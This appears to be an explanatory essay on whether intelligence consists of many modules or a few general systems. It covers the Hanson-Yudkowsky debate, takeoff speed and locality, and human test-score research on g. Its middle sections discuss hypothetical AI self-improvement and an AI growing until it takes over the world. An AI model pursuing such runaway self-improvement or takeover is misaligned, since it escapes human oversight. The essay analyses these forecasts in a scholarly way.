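# Is intelligence many small parts or a few large systems, and what does the answer mean for AI takeoff?

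## What does it mean to ask how many pieces intelligence has?

Some people who study minds and machines think intelligence consists of many separate abilities, each of which has its own machinery and can be improved on its own. Others think a few general mechanisms produce most of intelligence, and that abilities as different as chess and cooking depend on them. Psychologists have long disagreed about this. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes the choice between one ability and many as a central question for theories of the human mind.

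People who forecast AI have since taken up this question. If intelligence depends mostly on a few mechanisms, one group of engineers might find a large improvement to them and gain in every ability at once. If it depends on thousands of parts, those parts all need improving, and it is hard to see how one group could do that much faster than everyone else combined. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this at length in 2008, with Hanson arguing for many parts and Yudkowsky for few.

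### Two ways to define intelligence

Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. Calculating that average requires choosing the tasks and deciding how much each one counts. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that at least matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological classification, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 scored 57 percent, though newer models have since overtaken both.

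Legg and Hutter instead looked for what other people's definitions had in common. They had gathered more than 70, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). Their summary was that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that perceives and acts. It does not know its environment in advance, so it has to learn as it goes.

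One definition in Legg and Hutter's collection, from the psychologist H. Woodrow, is "the capacity to acquire capacity". It leads them to ask whether a young child, who can do far less than an adult but learns new things very quickly, is as intelligent as the adult. They argue that intelligence is learning as fast as the problem allows, because solving a hard problem immediately depends mostly on experience, and solving it eventually may require only trying every possibility.

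Their formal version turns out to be a kind of average too:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect to collect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Both definitions add up performance over a long list. Hanson's list can consist of things a system already does well, whereas Legg and Hutter start scoring the agent as soon as it enters an unfamiliar environment.

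That difference affects how much a single improvement can raise overall performance. Suppose a system is scored on 1,000 equally weighted tasks. Raising its score on one task from 0% to 100% raises the average by 0.1 percentage points. A change to how the system learns that adds five points to every task raises the average by five points, as much as taking 50 tasks from 0% to 100%.

The choice of definition doesn't settle whether any such change exists. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of an agent's capacities, without specifying what those capacities are. A system might learn fast because it has hundreds of unrelated tricks, and a single mechanism might produce a high average score over a thousand tasks. Finding out requires examining how the system is built.

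### What counts as a piece

A module is a part of a mind or program that does a particular job and that an engineer can change, or an injury can damage, largely without affecting the other parts. A mind or program can have obvious parts that fail this test of separability, because changing one substantially affects the others.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, imagines a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who learns only whether the whole combination is right has 100^10 combinations to search, and on average will try half of them, or fifty billion billion. Now suppose the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. The burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about five hundred tries. Both safes have ten dials, but the clicks let him tell when each dial is right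 and leave it alone.

Few real systems separate as cleanly as the clicking safe. Simon calls the usual case near-decomposability, meaning that interactions within each part are strong and those between parts are weak but not zero. He pictures a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room even out after a few hours, though the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature. So over a short period each room behaves almost independently of the others, and over a long period it responds only to their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next.

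How many parts does the building have? Over the first few minutes, about as many as there are cubicles. Over an afternoon, as many as there are rooms, and over a week, one. Simon also points out that whether a system qualifies as nearly decomposable depends on how small one insists that the leftover interactions be. The same goes for minds. Granularity, meaning how finely intelligence divides into parts that people can improve separately, is a matter of degree, and an honest answer comes with a time span and a tolerance attached. (Anyone who offers an exact number of modules in the mind has chosen both, whether or not they mention it.)

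Interaction matters so much because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A system of n parts contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. If 1,000 parts all interact with one another, an engineer has to keep 499,500 pairs compatible and recheck 999 of them after changing a single part. A watch in Simon's paper also has about 1,000 parts, but its maker builds small assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into each larger assembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into the watch. That makes 111 assemblies of ten things each, with 45 pairs inside each one, for a total of 4,995 pairs, a hundredth as many.

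Simon told the story to make a slightly different point, about interruptions. A rival watchmaker builds each watch in one go, and whenever the telephone rings, the unfinished watch falls apart. Simon estimated that if there is a one in a hundred chance of a call while the rival adds any given part, he needs about four thousand times as long per watch as the man who uses assemblies. Simon did not intend the number as a serious estimate for biology. He concluded that complex things that arise step by step tend to have stable parts, because those without them rarely have time to form. This gives some reason to expect modules in an evolved brain, but little indication of how large they are.

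Parts can be separable and still need one another to be useful. A mechanic can replace a spark plug without changing the rest of the engine, so the plug is a module, but neither the plug nor the engine is much use without the other. Economists call such parts complements, meaning that each is worth little unless the others are present and working.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary mean of the ten abilities lets brilliance in one make up for a complete lack of another, although in people the abilities depend on each other (reasoning needs working memory, for instance). A system that scores 50 on all ten abilities has the same ordinary mean, 50, as one that scores 100 on five and zero on the other five. Their geometric means, found by multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root, are 50 and zero. Fourati averages over a range of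 such means, which differ in how heavily they penalize low scores, and on that measure GPT-5 scores 24 percent and GPT-4 scores 7 percent.

He then recalculates GPT-5's overall score as if it had scored 30 percent, rather than zero, for storing new long-term memories. With the other nine scores unchanged, the overall score rises substantially. This result follows from the formula, and nobody built or tested such a model. But it illustrates how, in a system of many complementary parts, repairing the worst part can look from outside like a jump in general intelligence. A sudden broad gain is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the system has only a few parts.

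### Four separate questions

People state the disagreement in several ways and switch between them. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page on this dispute among AI safety researchers, lists some of them: whether progress comes in a few big chunks, whether intelligence is simple, whether anyone could understand its core, and whether a team can specialise in it, as a carmaker specialises in cars (no single trade makes cities, by contrast). To forecast AI, we need to keep four questions separate.

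- How is a mind divided? This is the question of granularity, and it concerns the finished thing.
- How many inventions does it take to build one? This is the lumpiness of innovation: how far the total value of progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the plain version is whether progress arrives in large chunks or in a slower, steadier stream.
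- How broad a range of tasks does one system serve best? This is task lumpiness: how far one broad system does many tasks more efficiently than separate narrow ones. Hanson drew the line between the two kinds of lumpiness in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a response to Eric Drexler's proposal to supply advanced AI as many specialised services.
- How far ahead can one project get? Here the answer depends on the other three and also on money, computing power, secrecy and how quickly rivals can copy.

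Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show how much the answers can differ. Engineers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model so that it gives the words that actually came next a higher probability. Engineers then train the model further on examples of good answers, and with rewards for responses that people or automatic checks rate highly.

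A model can acquire thousands of skills by applying one learning rule, invented once, to enough text, so nobody has to write separate modules for French and tax law. The single rule leaves other questions open. Inside the trained model, the skills might share most of their machinery, or they might be separate enough that an engineer could delete the French and leave the tax law intact. A company might find it cheapest to run one model for everything, or to train a separate one for each trade with the same rule. And if the inventor published the rule, every competitor with enough computers can use it too, so the inventor may gain no lead from the most important invention in the field.

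Something with few parts can also take many discoveries to build. A steel knife blade is a single piece of metal, but making a good one took centuries of small discoveries in metallurgy. Intelligence might similarly have one core mechanism that needs many modest inventions before it works well. Even a single decisive discovery need not produce a sudden jump. *Secret sauce for intelligence* points out that researchers might learn everything important about intelligence early and then wait years for hardware cheap enough to run it on.

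### Takeoff, fast or slow, local or global

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers on the subject have no agreed scale for its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes by the clock: a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, goes by the world economy. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. (At present a doubling takes about 25 years, on the essay's figure.)

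The two scales can give different labels to the same event. If output doubled in four years and then doubled again in the next year, Christiano would call the takeoff slow, but it would be moderate on Bostrom's scale because the whole upheaval took five years. In practice, people mainly want to know how much warning there will be. In a slow takeoff, governments and researchers can watch weaker systems at work and correct their mistakes before stronger ones arrive, while in a fast one they have to rely on whatever they prepared beforehand.

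A takeoff can be local or global, whatever its speed. It is local if one project, starting with a small share of the world's resources, overtakes everyone else, and global if many firms and countries speed up together. AI systems everywhere might improve enormously within a few months without anyone getting far ahead, or a single company might pull ahead of the rest over twenty years. "Foom", a term from Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 argument, usually means a fast, local takeoff.

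Granularity matters most directly for whether a takeoff would be local. Hanson accepts that smarter machines could greatly raise the growth rate of the whole world economy. But he doubts that one small project could outpace all the others within weeks, because he thinks a mind has no single part that, if improved, would make it better at everything.

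## Why did Hanson expect thousands of pieces and Yudkowsky a few?

Hanson and Yudkowsky began to argue in 2008, when they wrote for the same blog, but they agreed about a good deal. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a transcript of their live debate in 2011. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and that programming it directly would take a few big insights and many little ones. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Hanson still said in 2011 that he was fine with people working on the possibility.

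### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose engineers use their tools to make better tools, and those to make still better ones. UberTool sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, since he thought bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in all of human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

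The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. In Hanson's view, most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

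Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because too little of what his team produced improved the team's own abilities. He used the term recursivity for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its work or changes how the competitor itself is built. A better text editor saves an engineer some time but doesn't change the engineer's brain, while an AI that rewrites its own program changes the system that does the rewriting. Yudkowsky credited the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had pointed out in 1965 that a machine smarter than people would also be better than people at designing machines.

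The strength of that feedback depends on how many parts intelligence has, since improving one part in thousands barely affects the whole. The process can run away only if the AI finds improvements that affect a large share of its thinking, or finds a great many small ones faster than anyone else.

### Hanson's thousands of modules

Hanson gave his fullest account of the parts in 2014, in reply to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He claimed that brains and computers both do mental tasks by combining modules, and that most tasks use many of them, so a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks "probably needs thousands of good modules". Improving software is a wide-ranging task, so a system that was much better at it would need much better versions of all those modules. Hanson thought a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could not produce nearly that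 much innovation. He also expected everyone else to be improving and selling modules, and thought any feedback that helped the project would help its rivals nearly as much.

Hanson imagined someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, and that it will be powerful and involve iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging himself an industry, then waving it about in the town square and ordering everyone to bow. In fact, industry occupies thousands of places and needed thousands of inventions. The comparison makes Hanson's view easy to grasp, but it assumes the point in dispute, that intelligence is more like industry than like, say, gunpowder.

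Hanson estimated "thousands" without counting anything, relying partly on his nine years as an AI researcher, which ended in the early 1990s. In that time he never saw one choice of architecture, meaning a system's general design, make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. His experience is relevant, but it came before the large neural networks that now dominate the field, so it covers a limited range of designs.

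He had other reasons for putting content first, and listed them after the live debate in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011). Research on innovation finds that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and that widely useful ones are rarer. Intelligence covers essentially every mental task, so an insight that improved all of it would have to be among the most widely useful ever found. Hanson also cited Doug Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, the AI program whose architecture Yudkowsky most admired. Lenat himself concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, since the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. He went on to build Cyc, an enormous database of common-sense facts. Hanson admitted that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or the wrong format. (It is a little awkward for the case for content that its best example had not yet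 worked.)

In the live debate, Hanson compared a mind to New York. A planner could easily list the city's faults, such as badly placed roads and subway lines, and build a better-designed city in the desert. Hanson predicted that few people would move there, because a city's value comes mostly from the number of people in it and all the particular things they do.

Hanson did allow one route to a sudden jump. If scientists could scan a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, they would get all of its modules at once without inventing any of them. An almost-working copy of a brain isn't much use, so the last improvement to the scanning might suddenly make the copy valuable. His objection to local takeoff therefore rests on the difficulty of inventing thousands of parts quickly in one place.

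### Yudkowsky's ten insights

Hanson was counting the parts of a finished mind, while Yudkowsky was usually counting the discoveries needed to build one, so their estimates conflict less than they appear to.

Yudkowsky inferred that the brain contains some fairly general machinery, because people write programs and do science with brains that evolved in a world without computer programs or elaborate scientific arguments. He thought the small biological difference between humans and chimpanzees also supported this conclusion.

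He also argued that all healthy people have the same complex machinery. If a complicated mental organ required ten genes, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten (0.5^10 is roughly 0.1 percent). Evolution therefore has to build such machinery piece by piece, with each piece becoming common before the next can depend on it. If one design can produce both physicists and cooks, the difference between them must come mostly from what they have learned. But a shared design can still have many parts, just as all healthy adults have roughly the same 206 bones.

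His argument from size has a similar gap. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of data, most of which he took to be junk, and it has to specify the whole body. He concluded that the brain is less complicated than Windows Vista, and that nobody could infer from its design that building one would take a thousand deep mathematical insights. But a small file can describe many parts. If a tenth of the genome matters and a third of that concerns the brain, the remaining 25 megabytes could describe 5,000 modules at 5,000 bytes each. One reader of *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* objected that file size is a poor guide to difficulty, because one megabyte containing a thousand deep insights would be harder to understand than a vastly larger file mostly describing ordinary components.

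Yudkowsky thought about ten insights were missing, each roughly as big as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks. These networks are diagrams of how things influence one another, with probabilities attached. A system can use them to update its beliefs about some things when it gets evidence about another. Yudkowsky compared what an encyclopedia of cognitive science covered with what it left unexplained, and asked how many more ideas like Pearl's would fill the gap. "Definitely not one. Not a thousand. Probably not a hundred either," he said. He acknowledged that this was an intuition rather than a result anyone could check.

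Yudkowsky also thought a mind had parts. In the same transcript, he described "a bunch of major systems" that do particular jobs and cooperate. He pointed out that the body has one large heart, not a hundred little ones distributed around it. On this view, a mind could have modules, but few enough that improving one would matter a great deal.

### Why they trusted different evidence

Hanson classed AI with earlier innovations, which had mostly come in small pieces. Yudkowsky objected to this method in his post "The Weak Inside View". He thought people do best to expect a similar result when a problem closely resembles many earlier ones, but that past results are a poor guide when the underlying causes have changed. In that case, he thought it better to work out the causes and settle for rough conclusions.

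Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and more powerful computer chips. Human engineers produced that trend, so its pace must depend partly on how fast engineers think. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the work, progress ought to speed up, though Yudkowsky wouldn't say by how much. Hanson also accepted that past trends might not continue. He gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that his series of past growth rates would fail to continue.

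Even if Yudkowsky was right about method, that only gave him a reason to expect faster progress in general. A million fast minds spread across a thousand companies would also speed up progress. He still needed a separate argument that the important discoveries were few.

In another post, "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", Yudkowsky tried to explain why intelligence might look more complicated than it is. Alchemists memorised long lists of things they could do with acids, and the subject must have seemed to them like nothing but details. Much of it became easier once scientists worked out what substances are made of. In the 2011 debate he added that we know a star is hard to build because someone would have to gather a huge amount of hydrogen in one place. With minds, he argued, we know only that we are confused, and confusion can disappear quickly.

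Hanson answered that some systems are a mass of details, and that anyone counting on insights has to ask how often they come. He didn't find AI's record encouraging. Chemistry partly supports both views. The theory of atoms organised the subject, but a chemist making a particular drug still has to know a great deal about particular compounds.

### How many discoveries would be enough?

The two men also disagreed about how much an AI would have to improve before it could overtake everyone. Hanson imagined a series of deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness and giving it just enough ability to find the next one. Twenty of these would multiply its effectiveness by 2^20, or about a million. He thought this was far too little, because he estimated that an AI that started out unimportant and took over the world would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Growing by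 a factor of 10^20 takes about 66 doublings.

Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong distance to measure. He expected people to spend some years bringing the AI up to a critical point. From there it would need to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could develop nanotechnology, and further growth would follow from that. Two to six orders of magnitude is between 7 and 20 doublings, so the twenty insights that Hanson dismissed would cover even the top of Yudkowsky's range. (Neither scale is at all precise. Hanson's was the total capacity to do things, which he likened to economic output.)

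In 2011 Yudkowsky went further and said that one or two architectural insights might be enough. He noted that a laptop's processor ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron runs at about two hundred. A program that could do what a brain does, but a million times faster, would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Hanson replied that everyone has fast computers, so a project would need some other advantage to get ahead of the world.

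Hanson and Yudkowsky also used "architecture" and "content" differently, which makes part of their quarrel hard to settle. They came closest to noticing this when they discussed babies. Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby was raw data entering the right architecture. Hanson said that babies inherit a lot of information about what patterns to expect, and that parents then direct their attention and tell them things. He counted the inherited expectations as content, while Yudkowsky counted some very similar things, such as knowing to look for causes, as architecture. Yudkowsky also thought an AI could start with fewer of them than a baby has. Hanson later said that if architecture came in a million little pieces, he would call it content.

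Hanson counts any large collection of small design improvements as content, which makes it almost true by definition that content matters more. But it is still a factual question how much a learner needs built in before it can learn the rest itself, and whether one team could supply that much.

### Pinker's gadgets and Aaronson's Einstein

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker reached a view close to Hanson's without relying on economics. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains Pinker's essay about GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, and a reply. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, was about to spend a year at OpenAI.

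Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment." A good strategy for winning a basketball game is a bad one for losing it on purpose, and a strategy that works under one set of rules may fail under another. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected "better and better gadgets", such as the best possible translator or the best possible driver, rather than a "wonder algorithm", and saw no reason for the driver to be any good at babysitting.

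Aaronson asked him to imagine an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. A computer could in principle do this, if only by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson thought anyone would call the AI superintelligent if it also included sped-up copies of other great thinkers.

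Pinker doubted it, because Einstein was often wrong about quantum physics and not very practical about world politics. A thousandfold increase in speed also does little for a search whose size grows exponentially. If each possible theory is a string of bits, every extra bit doubles the number of theories to check, so a search that runs a thousand times faster can reach theories only about ten bits longer. Aaronson replied that the simulation would already have Einstein's talent for skipping most of the search, before anyone sped it up. That answers the objection about exponential search, but Pinker also argued that scientists have to wait for experiments and clinical trials however fast they think, and Aaronson's reply doesn't address this.

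The Einstein example shows that very powerful, broad intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show how many parts such an intelligence has. A simulation would copy every part of Einstein's brain, whether there are ten or ten thousand, and speed them all up together. The resulting jump would fall under Hanson's exception because it would come from copying a whole mind.

A better reply to the idea of gadgets came the following month, in the comments below Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker had compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He argued that machines can fly and see X-rays, but each ability uses its own technology, so nobody would learn much by studying "superpower" in general. Aaronson asked him to imagine a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations,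 and who asks why anyone would expect one machine to do all of that. Each job was hard, as the sceptic thought, but one machine can do them all. Pinker's step from many goals to many gadgets fails for the same reason. Computers do still need a separate program for each job, though, and that is roughly what Hanson means by a module.

### What they have said since

In 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general. He still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He said he would change his mind if he saw examples of a single large innovation making a big difference to a system's performance, and in particular evidence that human brains differ in important ways from other prim
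ates' brains in their architecture.

In 2021 Yudkowsky admitted that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. This was hardly a concession to Hanson, because Yudkowsky took the error to mean that reality could be more extreme than his own argument. He was confident that an AI well above the level of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann would improve itself explosively, but he was less sure about AI below that level.

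Hanson restated his position in 2023, after ChatGPT revived the argument. He still thought a sudden local takeoff would need several unlikely things to happen together, including the discovery of a method of self-improvement far better than earlier ones and useful across a very wide range of tasks. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares also kept to the older warning about superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They stressed that engineers grow modern AI through training and don't understand much of what results.

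Language models fit neither man's expectations from 2008 very well. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Yudkowsky had listed running the best available neural network on a huge supercomputer among the ways people persuade themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence. But he expected that, by default, researchers with shallow insights would build the first AI to take off, so his forecast did not require the builders to understand what they had made.

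### What each view predicts

Hanson and Yudkowsky both allow for some modules, some general mechanisms and plenty of learned knowledge, so finding an example of any of these does little to show who is right. They disagree about how large an effect each of these has.

| Where to look | If intelligence has thousands of parts | If it has a few major systems |
|---|---|---|
| Human brains | Many specialised circuits, each with a narrow job | A few large systems that many abilities share |
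| Human evolution | Many modest changes, with culture doing much of the work | A small change in design with very large effects |
| Skills of AI models | Training on one skill does little for unrelated ones | Better general learning improves unrelated skills together |
| AI products | Many specialised tools that firms combine | One broad system that does most jobs |
| AI research | Steady gains from many teams, and little difference between reasonable designs | Occasional changes in design that improve almost everything |

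Language models are a difficult case because they combine a general design with an immense amount of content. When a new model gets better at everything, Hanson can credit the content and Yudkowsky can credit the design. To separate the two explanations, an engineer would have to train two designs on the same text with the same computing power, then train one design on two different collections of text, and see which change makes more difference across very different tasks.

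## Do human test scores point to one general ability or several intelligences?

Psychologists had spent a century arguing, mostly from test scores, about whether intelligence is one ability or many before Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the question. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared pupils at a preparatory school on their schoolwork, musical talent and ability to tell two nearly identical notes apart. He reported in *General Intelligence* that pupils who did well at any one of these tended to do well at all the others.

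Spearman measured this tendency with correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means they show no such tendency. The lowest correlation in his table was 0.40, between musical talent and telling notes apart. Surprisingly, musical talent correlated more strongly with classics, at 0.63. Later researchers also found that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively in nearly every collection of tests. They call this pattern the positive manifold.

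### How to get a general factor out of a table

Factor analysis summarises a table of correlations with a few hidden quantities. The table here shows Spearman's correlations, with a last column from a modern calculation on his figures.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | .83 | .78 | .70 | .66 | .63 | .96 |
| French | .83 | – | .67 | .67 | .65 | .57 | .88 |
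| English | .78 | .67 | – | .64 | .54 | .51 | .80 |
| Maths | .70 | .67 | .64 | – | .45 | .51 | .75 |
| Pitch | .66 | .65 | .54 | .45 | – | .40 | .67 |
| Music | .63 | .57 | .51 | .51 | .40 | – | .65 |

Suppose each pupil has a single hidden quantity, g, and that a pupil's score in each subject depends on g and on something specific to that subject. A subject's loading is its correlation with g. If g is the only thing connecting two subjects, their correlation must equal the product of their loadings.

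With three subjects, you can find the loadings by hand. Let c, e and m be the loadings of classics, English and maths. Then c × e = 0.78, c × m = 0.70 and e × m = 0.64. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives c² = 0.85, so c is 0.92, which makes e 0.84 and m 0.76.

Three equations with three unknowns fit exactly here, so they don't test the assumption that there is only one factor. Six subjects do test it, because only six loadings have to fit 15 correlations. A computer searches for the loadings whose products come closest to all 15 correlations. The products of the loadings in the table are all within 0.06 of the observed correlations. For French and music, for example, the product is 0.88 × 0.65, or 0.57, which is what Spearman observed.

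Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in scores that g accounts for. g accounts for 92 percent in classics, 42 percent in music, and an average of 63 percent across the six subjects. In modern collections of tests, the figure is usually between 40 and 60 percent.

If all the correlations between tests are positive, the calculation always produces a general factor, on which every test has a positive loading. So finding g adds no information beyond the fact that the correlations are positive. How large g is and how well it reproduces the table of correlations are informative.

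Spearman claimed more than his data could support. In another group of children, he found a correlation of 0.38 between intelligence and sensory discrimination, and adjusted it upwards to allow for errors of measurement. The adjusted figure was slightly above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. Spearman concluded that exactly the same thing underlay both, but one would also expect such a figure from an adjustment based on very rough measurements.

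He also found an exception to his rule. He had two marks for Latin and two for French. What the two Latin marks had in common overlapped only about 74 percent with what the two French marks had in common, and the rest was specific to one language or the other. Similar tests can therefore share something besides g, and much of the research over the next ninety years was about how to describe it.

### Do different tests find the same g?

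If g depended on which tests a psychologist chose, it would reflect that choice more than intelligence. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) checked this using data from 436 adults who had taken 42 tests from three separate batteries. More than half were twins or triplets who had grown up apart, and most of the rest were their spouses and relatives. Different teams had designed the batteries, with different ideas about what intelligence covers. For instance, one emphasised verbal knowledge and finding rules, while another concentrated on patterns and shapes.

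The researchers calculated a general factor for each battery, and the correlations between these factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008), a follow-up by Johnson and other colleagues, repeated the finding with five batteries.

Moderate correlations between individual tests can produce figures this high. If every mental test correlates 0.4 with every other, the total score on any 15 tests will correlate 0.91 with the total on any other 15, whatever caused the original correlations. A statistical model that also removes the variation specific to each test will push the figure towards 1. The studies do rule out that g is just a product of one particular set of tests, but the researchers didn't claim to have found a single ability in the head. Johnson and colleagues wrote that their results shed no light on the biological basis of g.

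They also stressed that g leaves much unexplained, putting its share of the variation in mental ability at "perhaps half". The average share for individual tests is lower, at about 38 percent, calculated by squaring the loadings they list for all 42 tests and averaging the results. The loadings ranged from 0.85, for working out relationships in a family tree, to 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots. Much of the remaining variation was not measurement error, because people's scores on particular abilities agreed from one battery to another.

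School achievement has a general factor of its own. Kaufman (2012) compared it with the general factor from tests of reasoning, memory and similar abilities, and found an average correlation of 0.83, with higher correlations at older ages. Existing knowledge and skill at new problems are therefore closely but not perfectly linked in people, so human scores give only limited evidence about what happens when one is high and the other is low.

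### From seven abilities to a hierarchy

In the 1930s, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone rejected Spearman's theory and proposed seven primary abilities, including verbal comprehension, skill with numbers, spatial visualisation and memory. J. P. Guilford later proposed 150. They could disagree so widely partly because factor analysis allows more than one description of the same scores.

Imagine two verbal tests and two spatial ones. The tests within each pair correlate 0.58, and any verbal test correlates 0.40 with any spatial one. Here are two sets of loadings that reproduce those figures:

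| | General factor | Verbal-versus-spatial factor | Verbal factor | Spatial factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | .70 | .30 | .71 | .28 |
| Each spatial test | .70 | −.30 | .28 | .71 |

The left-hand pair of columns describes people as having a general ability and a leaning towards words or shapes, while the right-hand pair describes them as having two abilities and no general one. With several factors, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor, added up across the factors. For one verbal and one spatial test, the left side gives 0.70 × 0.70 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.40, and the right side gives 2 × 0.71 × 0.28, which is also 0.40. Because both descriptions give the same correlations, more data of this kind would not favour either one.

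Thurstone preferred the solution that came closest to giving each test a high loading on one factor and almost none on the others. The example can't quite reach that ideal if the two factors must be uncorrelated. If they are allowed to correlate, each verbal test can load only on verbal ability and each spatial test only on spatial ability, and the two abilities then correlate 0.69. Thurstone's primary abilities also correlated with one another in real data, so a general factor reappeared one level higher.

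Raymond Cattell and his student John Horn divided intelligence into fluid ability, which is skill at solving unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability, which is skill with what a person has already learned, such as vocabulary. Their theory implied that genes would influence fluid ability more strongly than crystallised ability. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) pointed out that studies had repeatedly contradicted this prediction, as Horn acknowledged. Cattell and Horn had also argued against a general factor, g, because they expected it to change from one test battery to another, but the comparison of three batteries contradicted this too. Johnson and Bouchard preferred to divide abilities into verbal, perceptual and mental rotation skills, with g above all three.

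In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data. He concluded that abilities form a three-level hierarchy, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, about eight broad ones (including fluid and crystallised ability) in the middle, and g at the top. Psychologists later merged his scheme with Cattell and Horn's. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of artificial general intelligence uses ten abilities drawn from the merged scheme.

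Carroll's hierarchy lets Spearman and Thurstone both be partly right, but some details still don't fit together neatly. *More than just 1 g* describes one such puzzle. Among the broad abilities, fluid ability usually has the closest relationship to g, yet among individual tests, those of crystallised ability usually have the highest loadings. The 42 tests show this too. Vocabulary tests had loadings of 0.81 or 0.82, while Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of unfamiliar visual patterns that many psychologists regard as an especially pure measure of g, had 0.67. (The participants took a slightly modified version of Raven's test.)

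### Gardner's eight intelligences

Howard Gardner, a Harvard psychologist, developed the best-known theory of several intelligences without relying on factor analysis. He had spent years studying people with brain damage, who often lose some abilities and keep others. He also looked at child prodigies, people with one exceptional skill despite serious disabilities, and what different cultures value. In *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, Gardner and Moran (2006) define an intelligence as a biological and psychological potential for processing information that people can use to solve problems or make things their culture values.

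Since Gardner published the theory in 1983, his list has grown from seven to eight. It includes linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial and musical intelligence. Bodily-kinesthetic intelligence covers skilled movement, interpersonal intelligence concerns other people's feelings and motives, and intrapersonal intelligence concerns one's own. The late addition was naturalist intelligence, the ability to tell apart plants, animals and other natural things. Davis, Christodoulou and Seider (2011), in *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences*, a chapter they wrote with Gardner, give the eight criteria he used to judge candidates:

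- The ability stands out from others in prodigies, savants or people with brain damage.
- It has its own basis in the brain.
- It develops along its own path.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history.
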